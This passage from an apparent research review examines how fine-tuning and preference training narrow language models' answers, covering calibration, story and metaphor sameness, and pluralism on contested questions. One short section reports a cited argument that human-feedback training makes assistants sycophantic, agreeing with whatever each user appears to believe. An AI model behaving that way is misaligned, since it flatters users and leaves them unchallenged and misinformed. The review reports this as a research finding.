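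Liu could test two other model lines at each stage of training. One starts from Mistral-7B and ends with DPO. The other, Tulu 3, starts from Llama-3.1-8B and ends with DPO and RL.

| Stage | Mistral line: single group | Mistral line: average groups | Tulu 3 line: single group | Tulu 3 line: average groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
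| Finished | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu blames DPO for the collapse. However, 1.5% of the 200 questions is only three questions, and 4.0% is eight. In the Mistral line, the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at SFT and at DPO. In the Tulu 3 line, it fell at SFT and then mostly recovered. Token entropy supports the claim better. In the Mistral line, it fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats at SFT and then to 0.776 at DPO, so DPO accounts for about 70% of the drop.

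The small effect of SFT is mildly reassuring for edited drafts. A whole round of SFT left some disagreement on 197 of 200 questions, so a modest difference between edited and from-scratch answers probably wouldn't remove that signal by itself. But Liu never varied the SFT data, and studies of other models differ on which stage narrows answers most. Qwen, which had by far the largest collapse, has no public version from between SFT and later training, so its collapse could have happened at either stage.

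Liu is an independent researcher who ran the experiments on a single Apple computer, using compressed models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model judged which TruthfulQA answers were correct, and it agreed with the test's answer key 77% of the time. The gap between base model and assistant doesn't depend on those judgments, and it fits what Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3, so that result is somewhat reliable. The exact percentages and the case against DPO will remain tentative until someone repeats the work with more questions and larger models.

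### Why SFT might preserve calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect SFT to harm calibration less than DPO does. They sampled 50 answers to each question and treated the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated: when about 70% of the samples agreed, the common answer was right about 70% of the time.

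Suppose a model's samples agree 70% of the time on questions where the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making that answer less likely, and cross-entropy training should make this easy correction. SFT uses the same loss, while DPO and RL don't. In a line of Mistral models much like Liu's, the SFT version was indeed better calibrated than the DPO version.

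The argument has conditions, and Nakkiran and colleagues haven't proved every step. The questions must resemble the training data, so the researchers don't expect the argument to hold on TruthfulQA. The model must also be able to predict roughly what it will answer before it starts writing. Base models that reasoned step by step about math problems couldn't do this, and their samples agreed with each other less often than their accuracy warranted.

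Edited drafts expose a further limit, because the loss rewards agreement with the training answers rather than with the facts. If every editor misses the same mistake in a draft, the model learns to repeat that mistake with near certainty. The model is then perfectly calibrated to the edited answers and wrong about the world. (This follows from the loss; Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test it.)

### What happens to calibration in practice

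Most experiments measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its calibration error is 20 points.

By this measure, fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found this on multiple-choice questions for several model families with different tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found it in every language tested, including some that probably weren't in the tuning data. Overconfidence therefore seems to spread well beyond the content of the example answers.

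Results are more mixed when models write their answers out. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared models before and after SFT in 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. Confidence became a worse guide to quality in 112 and a better one in 104. Of the statistically significant changes, 43 were for the worse and 47 for the better. The study tested whether confidence was higher for good answers than for bad ones, which can be true even if all the confidence levels are too high.

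None of these experiments changed only the variety of the answers. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) came closest in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on data from Alpaca, which a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, and another on an equal amount of data from OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. The Alpaca version was worse calibrated. They presume that Alpaca's lack of variety was the cause, but the two datasets also differ in subject, style and prompts.

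The share of training data that the model has already learned may also matter for edited drafts. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equally large sets of science questions with different shares of familiar facts. The larger that share was, the more overconfident the model became. On familiar questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, while its confidence kept rising.

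A model's draft mostly contains what models already know, so edited drafts could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues didn't test drafts, so this is only an inference. Their results don't support simply removing familiar material, because deleting a quarter of it improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. They also cite earlier evidence that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning can lead it to make things up.

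Variety and calibration don't always change together, either. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (*Are You Sure You're Sure?*, 2026) compared three base models with their assistant versions on three multiple-choice tests. They also sampled five explanations for each chosen answer and measured how much the wording varied. The table shows averages over the three tests, with the base model first.

| Model | Variety of explanations (0 to 1) | Calibration error, answer probabilities | Calibration error, stated confidence |
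|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 → 0.63 | 4.3 → 15.1 | 45.1 → 33.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.82 → 0.67 | 4.9 → 15.9 | 24.1 → 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 → 0.74 | 5.4 → 8.6 | 24.5 → 16.0 |

All three assistants gave more uniform explanations, and their answer probabilities became less reliable. But in two of them, stated confidence came clearly closer to actual accuracy. On grade-school science questions, Llama's average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82%. The base model had been far underconfident, so the increase narrowed the gap. These comparisons cover all the training after the base model, so they don't isolate the effect of SFT.

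### Whether editors keep expressions of doubt

A model learns when to write "I'm not certain" partly from example answers, so editors' changes to such phrases matter. An editor who has just confirmed a fact might reasonably delete a hedge, and another might add one after failing to find a source. Editors under pressure to shorten drafts could remove useful caveats along with padding, and the editors in *Beemo* shortened drafts in every category.

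None of the editing studies discussed here measured whether the assistant could still show its uncertainty. Counting hedges before and after editing would help but wouldn't be enough, because it also matters which answers lose them. Removing hedges mainly from correct answers makes the remaining ones more informative, but removing them from every answer to sound confident may teach the assistant to sound sure of everything. Even when an editor looks up the answer before deleting a hedge, the model learns the confident wording without necessarily learning the fact well enough to justify it on similar questions.

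### Measuring confidence without varied answers

Developers can train for calibration directly, which is the best reply to these worries. Huang and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the model to give the next token in an example slightly less than full probability and spread the remainder over the whole vocabulary. It reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, although it helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama more than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues discouraged overconfidence only on examples covering what the model had already learned, and cut Llama3-8B's calibration error by 57% on average. Neither method needs several answers to each prompt, so a developer could use either with edited drafts.

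Good calibration still doesn't guarantee a useful warning. An assistant that is right 55% of the time and reports 55% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which answers to check. Liu's results on TruthfulQA were close to this example. Rescaling token entropy cut its calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021 but left the order of the answers essentially unchanged, so it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model directly worked worse, since it labeled 89.7% of its answers true when 41.9% were correct.

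Developers also have signals that most users lack. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a score computed from the model's raw outputs, before software converts them into probabilities, to catch errors that repeat in every sample. Someone using a chat window can't compute that score or attach a probe, so they are left with reading the wording, asking again, or trying another company's assistant.

The last option may be the most useful when an assistant keeps giving the same answer. Tan and colleagues found that of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made the same mistake every time, Llama-3.1-70B also made that mistake consistently on only 9.6%. That share could be higher if both companies had trained their models on edits of similar drafts.

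## Creative writing and the generation of ideas

If a thousand parents ask an assistant for a bedtime story and all get one about the same lighthouse keeper, each family may be happy, but together they have one story when they could have had hundreds. A teacher who received thirty such stories as homework would notice the repetition immediately.

### Better stories, fewer kinds

Karouzos and colleagues gave story prompts to versions of Olmo 3. The base model's 16 samples amounted to 6.9 effective answers, while samples from the finished Think and Instruct models amounted to about 2.6. A language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. If the effective answers were equally common plots, the chance that two readers with the same prompt got the same plot would have risen from about 14% with the base model to about 38% with the finished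 models.

Comparing against the base model probably makes the loss of variety look larger than it was. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) left the Olmo 3 base model out of its experiment because the model's stories were incoherent and ignored the word limit. Some of the 6.9 effective answers were therefore probably different kinds of failed story. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it. Their training didn't reward good stories, so this result shows that variety can survive training, but not that it can survive training that improves the stories.

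The wording of Think's stories became more varied while their meanings became more similar. Measures of wording count distinct words and short phrases, so two stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper look varied if one mentions salt and brass and the other fog and lamps. Repetition within a story also lowers the score. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Gap* that base models often produce repetitive text when asked for stories. Part of the rise may therefore only mean that the trained model stopped repeating itself.

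### Sameness within and between models

Two benchmarks from 2025 measure sameness on a wider range of open-ended requests. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 of these from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, sampling 50 answers per request. They measured similarity with embeddings, which gave answers to unrelated requests a score of 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

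For *NoveltyBench* (2025), Zhang, Diddee and colleagues had 20 models answer each of 1,100 prompts ten times. A classifier trained on human judgments counted how many answers differed enough that someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing another. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The classifier agreed with people on 79% of test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix.

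They also combined variety and quality in one score, by imagining a user who asks for another answer with probability $p$ each time. For $k$ answers, the score is

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 if it doesn't. With $p$ at 0.8, a model that gives the same answer of quality 9 ten times scores 2.0, and a model that gives ten different answers of quality 5 scores 5.0. With $p$ at 0, the user reads only one answer and the scores become 9 and 5. So the ranking depends on how many answers a person wants to see.

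| Model | Different answers out of ten | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models usually gave fewer different answers than smaller ones from the same family. The smallest Llama was the most varied of all, but its answers were poor enough to leave it behind most of the others on the combined score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely more than the 2.2 that a model would get for repeating one perfect answer. (NoveltyBench's *Leaderboard*, with runs from March 2025, lists counts exactly one higher for the same models but identical combined scores, which leaves the order unchanged.)

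The similarity figures from *Artificial Hivemind* are harder to interpret. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. They measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some real sameness remains after this correction, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two answers share an idea.

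Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90.2% compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described a second group around time as a weaver, but only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Neither team collected a usable set of human answers, so nobody knows how often people would also choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowdworkers but abandoned it because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

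### How 2026 models compare

Newer models seem to be no more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found a statistically significant fall in variety over three years of releases, both on the Hivemind requests and on a standard creativity test in which models suggest new uses for everyday objects.

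D K and Hatzel compared model stories with human ones, which the Hivemind study did not do. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. In each test, an automatic method picked which of two candidate stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story. Its choices matched those of human annotators 82% of the time.

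When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the method picked it 80–90% of the time for nearly all the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. When people wrote both the reference and one candidate, the method picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. A typical human story was closer to a model's story than to another person's. D K and Hatzel interpret this to mean that models converge on an average narrative that resembles many individual stories without covering their range.

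The two human stories came from different people, while each pair of model stories came from one model. A single novelist asked twice might repeat herself too. But the comparison fits how people use assistants, since a thousand readers who once would have read many authors may now all ask the same model. The human stories also had at least 100 upvotes each, so bad writing alone can't explain their variety.

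A model can score higher than most people on originality and still have this problem. In *AlienBench* (2026), Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, to imagine a creature from another planet. Judges counted how many of ten features, such as movement and reproduction, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. Given the same simple prompt, every model had a higher average score than the 100 human participants did. Longer descriptions tend to score higher, because an omitted feature counts as ordinary. The score is an average over separate descriptions, so a model that invented one very strange creature and described it thirty times would score as high as a model that invented thirty equally strange creatures.

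### How much comes from the example answers

Editors tend to keep a draft's core content, so edited stories should keep most of the drafts' settings, characters and plots. It is less certain how training on those stories affects what the model writes.

Peeperkorn and colleagues compared how varied models' stories were at different stages of training. They used 53 prompts from the same forum, each with 50 human stories collected before language models were in wide use. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters then wrote 50 stories per prompt, each continuing the first 20 tokens of a human story to keep the base models on task. All five assistants wrote less varied stories than their base models. The assistants' stories fell within the range of the human stories more often, but covered less of that range. In OLMo and OLMo 2, the two model families with public intermediate versions, variety dropped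 most at the DPO stage. Ordinary users don't supply a human opening, so the stories they get probably vary even less.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, put more of the blame on pretraining. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them on the topics they would test. This was enough for clear favorites to appear on four of five topics. In further runs they added a single metaphor on each topic and sampled 100 new ones:

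- If the added example used the comparison the model already favored most, that comparison took 48–92% of the samples.
- If it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was 1–12%.
- If it used an implausible one, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't pick it up. The commonest metaphor for time was still a river, at 48%.

They conclude that SFT can amplify a favorite but can't introduce one. Their follow-up weakens the second claim, because the model did learn the sandwich after five to seven copies, under 1% of the training set. The result still counts against editing drafts, because a model's drafts are full of its favorites and a single example is enough to strengthen those. An annotator who writes from scratch may have an idea no model would suggest, but one example of it may have little effect, so varied data might need several examples of each unusual idea to help. The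 experiment covered only one small model and short metaphors, so this may not hold for stories.

Rare patterns in the data can also become common in the output. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had someone called Elias, a name roughly 900 times as frequent in these stories as in recent novels. One of the models was an Olmo 3 model, whose training data is public. Only 3.8% of the stories used in its later training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data.

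Hamilton and Mimno suspect that preference tuning steers models toward stories without adult content or copyrighted characters, though they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that lighthouses could be far more common than 3.8% among answers to a request as open as "Write a story", because many of the training stories are fan fiction, which probably answers requests for particular characters. If so, drafts for the vaguest prompts need variety the most.

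### People who create with AI help

The best-known experiments on people who write or brainstorm with a model date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Their results differ for individuals and groups. Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported that generative AI made individual writers' stories more creative but made the stories less varied as a set. Karouzos and colleagues recount that Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that were less distinct in meaning.

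These results concern the effect of having an assistant at all. To test the effect of training on edited drafts, researchers would have to give one group a narrower assistant and another a more varied one. Padmakumar and He's essay experiment came closest because it compared two models, and only the one trained on human feedback made the essays significantly more alike. But the two models differed in much more than their variety.

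### Getting variety back by asking for it

If users can recover the variety with a better prompt, narrow training data does less harm. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of asking for varied answers on 100 prompts, using three of the strongest models of the time. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers helped only a little. Asking for a different answer while the earlier ones stayed in the conversation worked much better, and the models then roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. All eight were co-authors from one institution, and a broader group would have given more varied answers.

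Jain and colleagues told models how their answers should differ, such as in genre or point of view for a story and in method for a math problem. This increased variety in the task categories where they considered it appropriate, and did not vary the answer where only one is correct. For the time metaphor task, the area covered by the answers on a two-dimensional map of meaning grew 1.7-fold for GPT-4o and 3.5-fold for Claude 4 Sonnet. However, a few unusual answers can enlarge this area, and similar maps in Schaeffer and colleagues' data captured only 25–41% of the variation.

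Jain and colleagues also argue that the supposed trade-off between variety and quality may come from measuring both without regard to the task. Rambling can score well on a general measure of variety, and a good story can lose points on a general measure of quality for being unusual. The Hivemind study, in which 25 people rated each answer, offers some support. Automatic scorers agreed less with those ratings when the answers were of similar quality, so they may rate one story above another when people find both equally good.

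Whole stories have proved harder to diversify than short answers. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and told it to make its own story as different as possible. Each model's stories became somewhat less alike, but they remained much closer to other models' stories than to human ones. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 had a clear effect only on the version of Olmo 3 whose training had stopped after SFT, which suggests that preference tuning makes narrowing harder to undo.

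Asking for another answer also helps an individual more than a group. If a thousand people get the river metaphor and all ask for another, they may all get the thief metaphor. None of these experiments measured whether second answers differ between users.

None of these studies listed the ideas that training had made rare and then checked whether a prompt brought them back. A rough calculation suggests that ruling out the model's most common idea would only partly restore them. Suppose a varied model gives some idea in 2% of its answers, while a narrower model gives it in 0.1% and its most common idea in 80%. The chance of seeing the rare idea at least once in 50 attempts is 64% with the varied model and 5% with the narrower one. If the user rules out the most common idea, and its probability is divided among the other ideas in proportion to their existing shares, the rare idea rises to 0.5%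 of answers and the chance of seeing it in 50 attempts rises to 22%.

The closest evidence, from Schaeffer and colleagues, looks similar. They tried five rewordings designed to get more original metaphors. With the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled. They didn't measure whether quality suffered.

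Asking for a list may produce a wider range of ideas. With the plain prompt, 132 of the 750 answers about time contained several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the whole set appeared only in those answers. Most of them came from five of the 15 models, so a user's chance of seeing a rare idea may depend on which assistant they ask.

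## Advice, opinions and contested questions

Someone who asks an assistant whether voting should be compulsory might want to hear the main arguments, get help with a case they already believe in, or find out what other people think. If the assistant gives everyone the same answer, it may meet only one of these needs. Measures of response diversity can't show whether an answer gave the person what they wanted, so evaluators need other standards for contested questions.

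### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to represent people who disagree:

- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, often combined in one reply. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.
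- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of political thought.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would give it.

In a hypothetical country, 50% of adults oppose compulsory voting, 35% support it and 15% support it only for national elections. The table compares three assistants that might answer a question about compulsory voting there.

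| What the assistant does | Each reply covers all three views | Replies match the population | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for one view each time, in the proportions 50, 35 and 15 | No | Yes | 2.7 |
| Sets out all three views every time | Yes | No | 1 |
| Argues against compulsory voting every time | No | No | 1 |

Narrowing could turn the first assistant into either of the others. The second and third have the same effective number of answers, but the third leaves out the views of half the country. The third could also push public opinion in one direction, since Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that models' advice affects people's judgments. Any of the three might be steerable, meaning that it can write a good case for compulsory voting when asked.

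More variety between answers isn't always better for the user. If an assistant argues for one of several views at random, someone who asks once hears only that view. SFT on answers written from scratch could produce such an assistant if each annotator argues for their own view. For advice, similar drafts that all explain the reasonable views would be better training data. This is the best argument for edited drafts on contested questions, but it holds only if the drafts cover those views.

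Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a poorly chosen range leads to false balance, where a weak claim gets as much space as a well-supported one. They suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models struggle to do this. They also accept that one model may be unable to meet all three standards at once.

### One long answer instead of several short ones

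In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that fine-tuned models combine in one answer the information that a base model spreads over many. If they are right, samples can become more alike without losing any useful information.

The researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version. One set of 434 short questions covered controversial topics, such as whether a pay gap is a myth. Another set of 50 asked for advice or other open-ended answers. They sampled five answers to each question and measured what share of word stems the answers had in common. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness and depth from 1 to 5.

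| Measure | Controversial questions, base → chat | Open-ended questions, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared between samples (0 to 1) | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.11 → 0.34 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 → 4.78 | 3.08 → 4.94 |
| Depth | 1.49 → 4.48 | 2.36 → 4.72 |
| Length, compared with the base model | 11 times | 3.7 times |

As a test of whether the chat model had lost anything useful, GPT-4 judged how fully a chat answer covered the information in each base answer. Base answers that contained something the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful, and helpful base answers mostly contained information the chat model had also included.

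They had GPT-4 label each answer to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model's answers were labeled "both" much more often and varied less between samples. This made the chat model less distributionally pluralistic but more Overton-pluralistic than the base model.

The test could easily miss rare views. A view that appears in 2% of the base model's answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in five samples. GPT-4 might also rate an unfamiliar view as unhelpful, so losing that view would look like filtering out a bad answer. An answer can also count as "both" even if it gives one side a paragraph and the other a single clause.

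Longer answers explain much of Llama's result, but other assistants' answers may be just as alike without being as long. On the controversial questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were about a quarter as long as Llama's and even more alike, with an overlap of 0.45. Lake and colleagues don't report stance labels for that model. Length matters for edited drafts because editors often shorten them, as they did for *Beemo*. If an editor cuts the second or third view from a long draft, the answer becomes easier to read but presents fewer views.

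In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues showed the base model some of the chat model's answers and a summary of what the next answer should contain. On the open-ended questions, the closest of the base model's five attempts was about as similar to a chat answer as two chat answers were to each other (0.33 and 0.34). They conclude that fine-tuning mostly selects from what the base model can already do. But someone whose view has disappeared from the chat model's answers needs the chat model to still be able to express what the base model could, and the experiment didn't test that.

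### Contested questions in Olmo 3

To see whether training imposes a single perspective on contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on 500 prompts from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. They measured semantic distance and how often the model's answers contradict each other. For the second measure, a classifier estimates whether a sentence in one answer implies or contradicts a sentence in another. The score is above 1 when contradiction outweighs implication.

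| Stage | Think: semantic distance | Think: contradiction score | Instruct: semantic distance | Instruct: contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 1.09 | 0.408 | 1.09 |
| After SFT | 0.100 | 1.04 | 0.141 | 0.93 |
| After DPO | 0.089 | 1.07 | 0.096 | 0.97 |
| Finished | 0.091 | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.95 |

Think, which learned from two related teachers, lost 75% of its semantic distance at SFT and 78% by the end of training. Karouzos and colleagues say that two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives these questions require. But Instruct, which started from Think's SFT model and then learned from more sources, also lost 78% by the end of training. A language model judge preferred both finished models' answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time.

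These losses don't show that either model dropped any views. Answers to the PRISM prompts averaged 723 words across the 13 models, which is enough to cover several views in one answer. If every answer covered the same range of views, semantic distance would be low and Lake and colleagues' argument would apply.

Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different stances or incoherence, so the contradiction scores don't establish that Think kept a range of opinions that Instruct lost. The ambiguity arises partly because the method pairs sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one answer with the first of another. Two balanced answers that present the same arguments in opposite orders could therefore count as contradictory. So could two well-argued answers that take opposite sides, or two confused ones. The scores are also all fairly close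 to 1, so the difference between the models may have little practical meaning.

Labeling the stance of each whole answer, as Lake and colleagues did, would distinguish some of these possibilities. If a model has several coherent positions, its answers would differ from one another but each would be consistent, whereas an incoherent model would also produce contradictions within a single answer.

### Whose views a model matches

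Finding that a model's answers have narrowed doesn't show whose views are missing. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats how a model should handle disagreement separately from whose judgments define success. The model's answers could be compared with the views of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group within one. A model could move closer to a country's average view while moving away from the views of one of its minorities.

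Sorensen and colleagues compared models with people in several countries, using multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. The table shows the distance between each model's answers and people's, before and after fine-tuning. A distance of 0 means the model chose each option as often as people did.

| Model | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fine-tuned as Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
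| LLaMA, fine-tuned as Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

Every model moved away from both populations. But the American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, so even the base models were further from either country than the countries were from each other. A base model is therefore a poor proxy for public opinion, and some of what fine-tuning removes may never have represented anyone. The two versions of LLaMA also moved by very different amounts. Alpaca, which was fine-tuned using only SFT on model-written answers, moved the least of the LLaMA and Gemma models, so model-written training data doesn't always cause a large shift.

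These results are compatible with Lake and colleagues' findings. A multiple-choice question makes a model pick one option, even if it would explain several views in a written answer. An assistant can therefore inform voters better even if it reproduces people's survey responses less accurately.

A model can also vary its answers without representing people who think differently. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, examined this with two tasks that people had already done. In one, people twice chose the color they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Asking twice helped separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency. In the other, people judged which animals or American politicians were most alike, and a statistical model estimated how many different versions of each concept the group held.

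The researchers simulated groups of people with ten open models by changing the temperature or the prompt. None of the models matched the human group's diversity on colors, and only a few, all without preference training, matched it on concepts. Models with preference training were usually at least as uniform as their counterparts without it, although Gemma was an exception on colors when the researchers varied the temperature. Some of those counterparts had already gone through instruction fine-tuning (SFT), so SFT can't account for all of the lost diversity.

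Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than asking the model to play different people did. Users may therefore be unable to recover missing perspectives by asking an assistant to answer as a farmer or a nurse. But color associations differ greatly from political opinions, and the tasks didn't test whether a model can argue well for a position it rarely takes.

A steerable assistant can fail by agreeing with whatever each user seems to believe, so that its answers vary between users but never challenge them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human feedback encourages this, so a model whose answers look varied across a population can still lack pluralism within a single conversation. Adding variety to the SFT data wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the assistant could learn to give each opinion to the users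 who already hold it.

### Whether annotators accept a draft's opinion

An annotator who supports compulsory voting may receive a well-written draft that argues against it. The draft contains no factual mistakes, so an annotator looking for errors has no reason to change its conclusion. Project rules can also discourage edits based on opinion, as the *HelpSteer3* rules did.

If annotators hold the same views as the country in the earlier example, 50% of the answers they write from scratch will oppose compulsory voting. If they all edit a draft that opposes it instead, and 70% of those who disagree leave its stance alone, the share of answers against compulsory voting rises to 85%, and the share in favor falls from 35% to about 10%. Individual annotators' biases partly cancel out in a large group, but the drafts' bias doesn't, because every annotator starts from the same stance.

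Suggestions from a model can strongly influence how people label text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers mark the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccine decisions in New York, with five people labeling each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which they could reject. Without suggestions, a majority applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority applied 81–87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. The share applied by all five annotators rose from 8% to 28–38%.

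The shift changed what a reader would conclude from the data. Unaided annotators found people basing their vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while annotators with suggestions found this in 19. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, since annotators with suggestions failed the attention checks no more often than unaided annotators. They also weren't faster, though they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

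The majority figures overstate how far each person moved. If five people each have a 40% chance of applying a label, a majority will apply it 32% of the time. Raising each person's chance to 70% raises the majority's to 84%. SFT usually uses individual answers, so the smaller, individual shift is the relevant one. Choosing a label also takes less thought than arguing for a position, and experts may resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do.

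Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied something closer to the editing of full drafts. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph for each proposal, based on the person's rating of it, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

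Participants changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. But more than 10,000 readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved a model rated the writers of the model-assisted ones 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Readers' impressions of those writers also varied less on 22 of 29 measures.

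Some of this narrowing was an improvement. The models changed weak writing most, so people who had written poorly caught up with those who had written well. The models also made people's views seem more extreme, which is harder to defend because most participants said they didn't want it. Warning a new group that the model might distort their views didn't make them edit more.

The participants had already worked out their opinions, and the model knew something about those opinions before it wrote. An annotator who receives a standard draft has neither advantage, so the draft could influence them more. But a developer can train and pay annotators to check a draft's stance. Röttger and colleagues measured how readers perceived the writers, so their results don't show how often annotators would approve a draft that argues against their own view.

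Developers could ask annotators for their views before generating a draft, but the benefit would depend on how much the annotators wrote first. The average distortion across 20 scales was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or bullet points. It fell to about 5 when the model rewrote the person's full paragraph, but by then the person had already done the writing that editing was supposed to save. An option that requires less work, which Schroeder and colleagues suggest for labels, is to show annotators alternative ideas instead of a single set of suggestions. For a question about compulsory voting, developers could give each annotator one draft for and one against, and ask for an answer that treats both fairly.

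## Exploration in later reinforcement learning

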